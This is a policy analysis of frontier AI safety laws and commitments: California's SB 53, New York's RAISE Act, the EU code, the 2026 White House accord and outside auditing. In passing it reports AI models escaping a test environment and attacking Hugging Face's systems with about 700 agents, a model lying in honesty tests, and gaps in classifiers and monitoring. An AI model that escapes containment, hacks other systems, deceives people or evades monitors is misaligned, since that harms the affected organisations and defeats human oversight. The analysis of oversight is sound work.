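Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill also included mandatory audits and bans on some releases. SB 53 has none of these provisions. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch".

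The law's text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use
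- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days
- publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the day it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
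- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The third duty addresses late reports, such as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which voluntary promises had not prevented. A company must now publish at least a summary on the day it releases a model covered by SB 53, unless it is giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

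Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the American think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Companies rarely publish these figures, so the list is probably incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they comply with the law or have documents for complying with it.

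Only California's attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law does not say how to count violations, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what qualifies as a violation. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, February 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building up his office's expertise in AI.

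California's Attorney General will depend heavily on employees for evidence. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation.

### Which catastrophes count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

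The definition includes much smaller disasters than the harms Anthropic's policy calls "catastrophic", such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. But it is narrow in other ways. A $2 billion cyberattack that a criminal planned using a model would apparently not count if the criminal supervised the model throughout. Most company frameworks do cover help for human hackers.

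The definition also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't argue that its model's advice on weapons is harmless because a rival's model gives the same advice. The law is stricter here than the promises of several companies, which are weaker because they count only the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

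### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

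New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, and one of the legislative findings published by the New York State Senate, on developers taking "due care", is almost word for word the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended law adopts California's revenue threshold and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the areas where New York's law still differs, including incident response, disclosure of who owns a developer, and oversight.

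The difference in oversight could be the most important. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the RAISE Act (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It might use this power to specify what an adequate framework contains, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS notes that the Illinois law requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used any.

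### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These requirements apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models as subject to them.

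The Act gives little detail about how to carry out these duties. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way.

The code's safety and security chapter resembles the Seoul commitments but specifies many details they left open. Signatories give the AI Office a framework that sets measurable risk tiers and explains what makes a risk acceptable. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they send the office a report on each model, normally before release. They must use independent evaluators unless they cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. CSIS reports that this rule caused heated debate, with the computer scientist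 Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, saying companies should not "grade their own homework" and companies saying the rule went beyond the Act.

The code also covers large-scale manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and signed the code that summer. The company therefore has to assess this risk for European regulators, although its voluntary policy no longer covers it.

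In August 2025, the signatories of the whole code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul when it signed. If one of its models is above the threshold, the AI Office should have a framework that the public has never seen. The code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk, so outsiders may learn less from it than from SB 53.

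The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, so a signatory that departs from the code has not automatically broken the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

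| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Models of at least 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose whether it took place | The same | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
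| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), its safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities. These safeguards mainly limit what users can do with the model.

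The Midas Project, the watchdog that tracks the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's answer.

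OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and internal experts' assessments that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

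The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

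OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support, since ailabwatch was unsure what the framework required well before this dispute began. But OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording, and it published its interpretation only when it released a model that depended on that interpretation. The second point depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the doubt would have been a reason to apply the safeguards, whereas OpenAI concluded from its uncertain measurements that it did not need them.

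The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. If the case went to court, a judge would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for its own use. Unclear wording could help the company by making it harder to prove that it broke its framework and by making a mistaken claim of compliance look reasonable and honest.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed sentence before the release and published its reasons within 30 days. The law would then have required no extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the change would have been public.

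### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

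The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights count only if they kill or injure someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, is the closest to what happened. But it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

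On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law the company had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI wanted the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had already begun doing this itself.

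Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller ones would struggle to pay for compliance. He added that the protections might still be necessary. His concern has little force while the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become serious if California lowered that threshold.

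### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose SB 53 applied to both G42, which specifically promised to pause if security fell short, and Nvidia, which promised to pause "when necessary". If neither paused, the attorney general would have a much stronger case against G42, so a careful lawyer would advise G42 to copy Nvidia's wording.

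SB 53 does little to counter this incentive. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, but the law does not limit how dangerous a model may be or set a minimum strength for the safeguards. Stanford Law School concludes that the law only produces "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

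Defenders of the law reply that publication and liability will discipline companies. Brookings argues that the yearly updates, regular summaries and incident reports create continuing oversight, and that the definition of catastrophic risk sets a duty of care that courts can assess. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws, but acknowledges that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and build its capacity to evaluate them.

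The California legislature wrote in SB 53's introductory findings that safety depends partly on developers taking due care, but the enforceable sections require a company to disclose its approach and follow it, and a company with a weak approach can do both. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue for negligence. They might use competitors' stronger frameworks as evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, which gives companies some reason not to let their own become much weaker.

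Publishing a framework also puts less pressure on a company than it might seem to. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks they graded scored poorly despite having been public for months. They concluded that the frameworks were more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Two of the biggest retreats came soon after it took effect: Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and xAI removed its numerical release conditions in June. Both changes reduced the risk that the company would clearly break a promise. But Anthropic mainly cited competition for its decision, several companies had weakened their frameworks before the law existed, and a $1 million penalty is a minor concern for companies of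 this size.

The better remedy for vagueness is a minimum standard set by someone other than the company. The European code partly does this by requiring measurable risk tiers, and New York's new office could do it through rules. Either standard can go out of date, but a company cannot lower it on its own.

### Separate documents for the law

A developer can also keep its legal duties separate from its voluntary promises. Anthropic calls its RSP a "voluntary framework" and says it will use separate documents to address any legal requirements that differ from it, including SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI published its own framework for California and the EU in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project filed a complaint based on the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy. Anyone making a similar complaint now would first have to check whether the promise also appears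 in the legal document.

Keeping goals and duties in separate documents has an advantage. If every sentence of the RSP were enforceable, Anthropic would have a strong reason to remove ambitious goals that it might miss. But the separation leaves the most demanding promises where the attorney general is least able to enforce them, and a company can weaken them without necessarily having to justify the change under SB 53.

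The law partly covers the voluntary documents, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could sue a company that claimed in its voluntary policy to be monitoring all internal use of its models when it knew it was not. Suing over a broken promise would be much harder, since a company can sincerely intend to do something and later change its mind.

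Legal force therefore makes some parts of a commitment last longer than others. A large developer can no longer go without a framework, as several Seoul signatories have. It can still make material changes to its SB 53 framework, but it must publish a justification within 30 days. When xAI removed its numerical conditions, its new framework gave no reason. If that was its SB 53 framework and the change was material, xAI had to publish a justification, which it may have done elsewhere.

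The laws can age as well. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same weakness, since a developer that learns to train equally capable models with less computing power could fall below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026.

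## The 2026 White House accord and outside auditors

California's law makes a large developer disclose whether outsiders assessed its models, but doesn't require it to invite any. On 29 September 2026, six developers promised the US government that they would invite outside assessors. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, alongside President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains, so the accord covers existing models.

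### What the companies signed

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack or access other systems "in unintended ways".
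2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer reflects that summer's containment failures. It applies during training, so it covers incidents like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Most company frameworks had not addressed such incidents.

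The accord requires a company to fix "issues", but it sets no capability threshold at which the company must stop training or withhold a model. Neither the auditor nor the government can block a release. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

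Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of these practices. The outside auditor is the most substantial addition. In its December 2025 survey, METR found no promise of outside review in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Nvidia. OpenAI dropped its promise of independent audits in 2025.

The second layer could also matter, depending on how much power the internal team has. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. A team that can only raise concerns might also have been ignored. The accord requires companies to "empower" the team but does not specify whether it can, for example, halt a training run.

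### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. A government task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies, with SpaceX now replacing xAI. The first two columns below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

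| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell if a company missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since most of the companies can point to an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
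| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance | Perhaps, but a company that aimed to meet and failed has kept its word |

Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still release several models before the first audit ends. The standards are also internal, so each company may write its own minimum and then pay an auditor to check that the company meets it.

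### The case for a voluntary accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

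Johnson's point is the strongest of these, because a detailed law can age as badly as a company's framework. A law could avoid this by requiring the same four layers, which aren't tied to any particular ability or test. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to codify them later. Trump's argument about complexity is weaker, because if an auditor can understand the models well enough to check a company's controls, a regulator could require the audit and read the result.

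Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may not satisfy the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

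Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead. Courts may impose some liability without a new law. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which alleges that the company broke California's computer fraud law. If the suit succeeds, developers would have a financial reason to contain their models, regardless of which commitments they have signed.

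A second joint pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed in Europe on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts go beyond the White House accord, and with them the Australian authorities might have learned sooner about the OpenAI agent on their health portal. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

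### What an outside review can check

The accord mainly calls for outsiders to check whether a company did what it promised, rather than to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor who tests whether monitoring is "operating as intended", for example, does not question what the company intended the monitoring to do.

For eleven months, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. An outside auditor could have discovered this by checking whether the classifiers had run on a random sample of conversations. If the contractors' conversations made up 0.1 percent of all use, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 3,000 a 95 percent chance. But this works only if the auditor samples from every platform where people use the model. The setting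 that disabled the classifiers also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so an auditor who sampled only from the classifiers' logs could have found nothing wrong.

Even a perfect record of compliance may mean little. In 2025 an auditor could have correctly confirmed that Grok 4.1 met xAI's honesty condition, which required the model to lie less than half the time in a test, even though it lied 49 percent of the time.

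An auditor needs a standard to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic's estimates of the risk from novel weapons ran as high as 1 in 50 per decade. An expert could check the evidence and the multiplication, but could not tell from them whether 1 in 50 is too high. That depends on what people gain from the models, who would be harmed, and who has the right to decide for them. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had adequately defined how much risk it would accept, so an auditor cannot apply the company's own limit either.

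Checking compliance also involves judgement. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the same sentence of the Preparedness Framework differently, so an auditor would have had to choose a reading before checking anything.

### Options for a compliance review

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company could have an independent party check whether it follows its own framework. Such a review can make the company more likely to comply and give other people grounds to trust it. It also costs money, can embarrass the company and creates a security risk, because more people see confidential information. The paper suggests that practices from other industries can reduce these problems, and sets out options for six decisions:

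- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
- what the company or the reviewer discloses to the public
- how the findings affect the development and release of models
- when reviews take place.

For each decision, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The choices affect one another. A reviewer with full access may be of little use to the public if the company keeps the report secret, and a frank report may come too late if the company commissions it after release.

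*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have auditors do more. It defines auditing as rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It sets out four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments at the start of 2026 lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

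Many testers had much less than that. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several testers often shared one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests. A company could hire a tester under these conditions and still meet the December deadline.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

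Two of the signatories have gone further by embedding evaluators, who work inside the company but for another organization. Anthropic had committed to this shortly before the accord. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work with access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

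In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Those sources are useful, but Anthropic chose the documents and METR had to know what to ask. An evaluator who can use a company's internal tools is more likely to notice a problem that nobody there has mentioned.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table applies the six decisions to both arrangements and to the accord.

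| Decision | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Any independent auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Information | Not specified | Similar to an employee's access | What each assessor's agreed scope covers |
| Assessment | Whether controls operate as intended | METR's own assessments of risk | Set by each agreed scope |
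| Disclosure | Reports to a board committee | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Effect on models | Board committee ensures that the company fixes problems | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December, no date for results | Continuing | A first phase, from November 2026 |

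The right to publish without a veto is the most valuable part of both arrangements, because it lets embarrassing conclusions reach the public. Redaction limits how far anyone can check those conclusions, as with METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic. A one-month publication delay could also have kept an assessor's objection to OpenAI's Astra from the public until people were already using the model, because OpenAI released it 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical.

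Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter, as well as access.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit chooses and pays them, because a strict auditor may lose the client to a lenient one. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its study of research acceleration and has other funding. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months.

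Other signatories may hire commercial auditors, and two people in that business have warned about the missing rules. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked in Fortune who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market also protects firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Both writers would profit from rules that favour established auditors, but they are right about the incentive, because nothing in the accord prevents a company from choosing the least demanding auditor.

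A common standard would help, and Deutscher notes that in 2025 a start-up, AIUC, released one for AI safety audits. A shared testing body would address the incentive more directly, since a company could not choose a more lenient examiner. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

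An auditor's independence depends on more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before METR's team started work, argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

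The last objection is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor represents a government that can order the bank to change. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic can ignore it or end the arrangement. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

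The objection about social ties is weaker, since METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Also, few people understand frontier models well without knowing some of the people who build them, so a government inspector would face much the same problem, although conflict-of-interest rules could exclude people with the closest ties.

Deep access also makes an evaluator a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a breach could expose much more at an evaluator that works inside two leading developers.

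### Whether promises about process last longer

A promise to have controls and an auditor does not depend on predictions of what models will be able to do, on tests that could become too easy, or on what rivals release. It also applies to dangers that nobody listed in advance, as OpenAI's isolation rules of November 2026 do. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

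Promises about process have not always lasted. After a year, Anthropic dropped its three-month test schedule and its sixfold safety margin but kept its threshold for biological and chemical weapons in a revised form. OpenAI's promise of independent audits lasted 16 months. The dropped promises were all specific enough to become inconvenient. The 2023 White House pledge to red-team new models has held up better, partly because almost any amount of red-teaming satisfies it.

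The accord will probably last for the same reason. A company could keep all four layers while its models became far more dangerous, as long as its controls still worked as designed. If it designed a filter to stop the jailbreaks of 2026, an auditor could find it "operating as intended" in 2028, after attackers had switched to other methods. With a threshold, the company would at least have to decide whether the old filter was good enough, or explain why it had changed the threshold.

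Outside access is the main exception, because it can become more useful as models improve and more of the best evidence exists only inside the companies. An evaluator who can see that evidence can recognise that something has changed without relying on a threshold written years earlier. The accord does not secure this kind of access, since Anthropic could replace METR's six staff with an auditor who visits once a year and still keep its promise to the White House.
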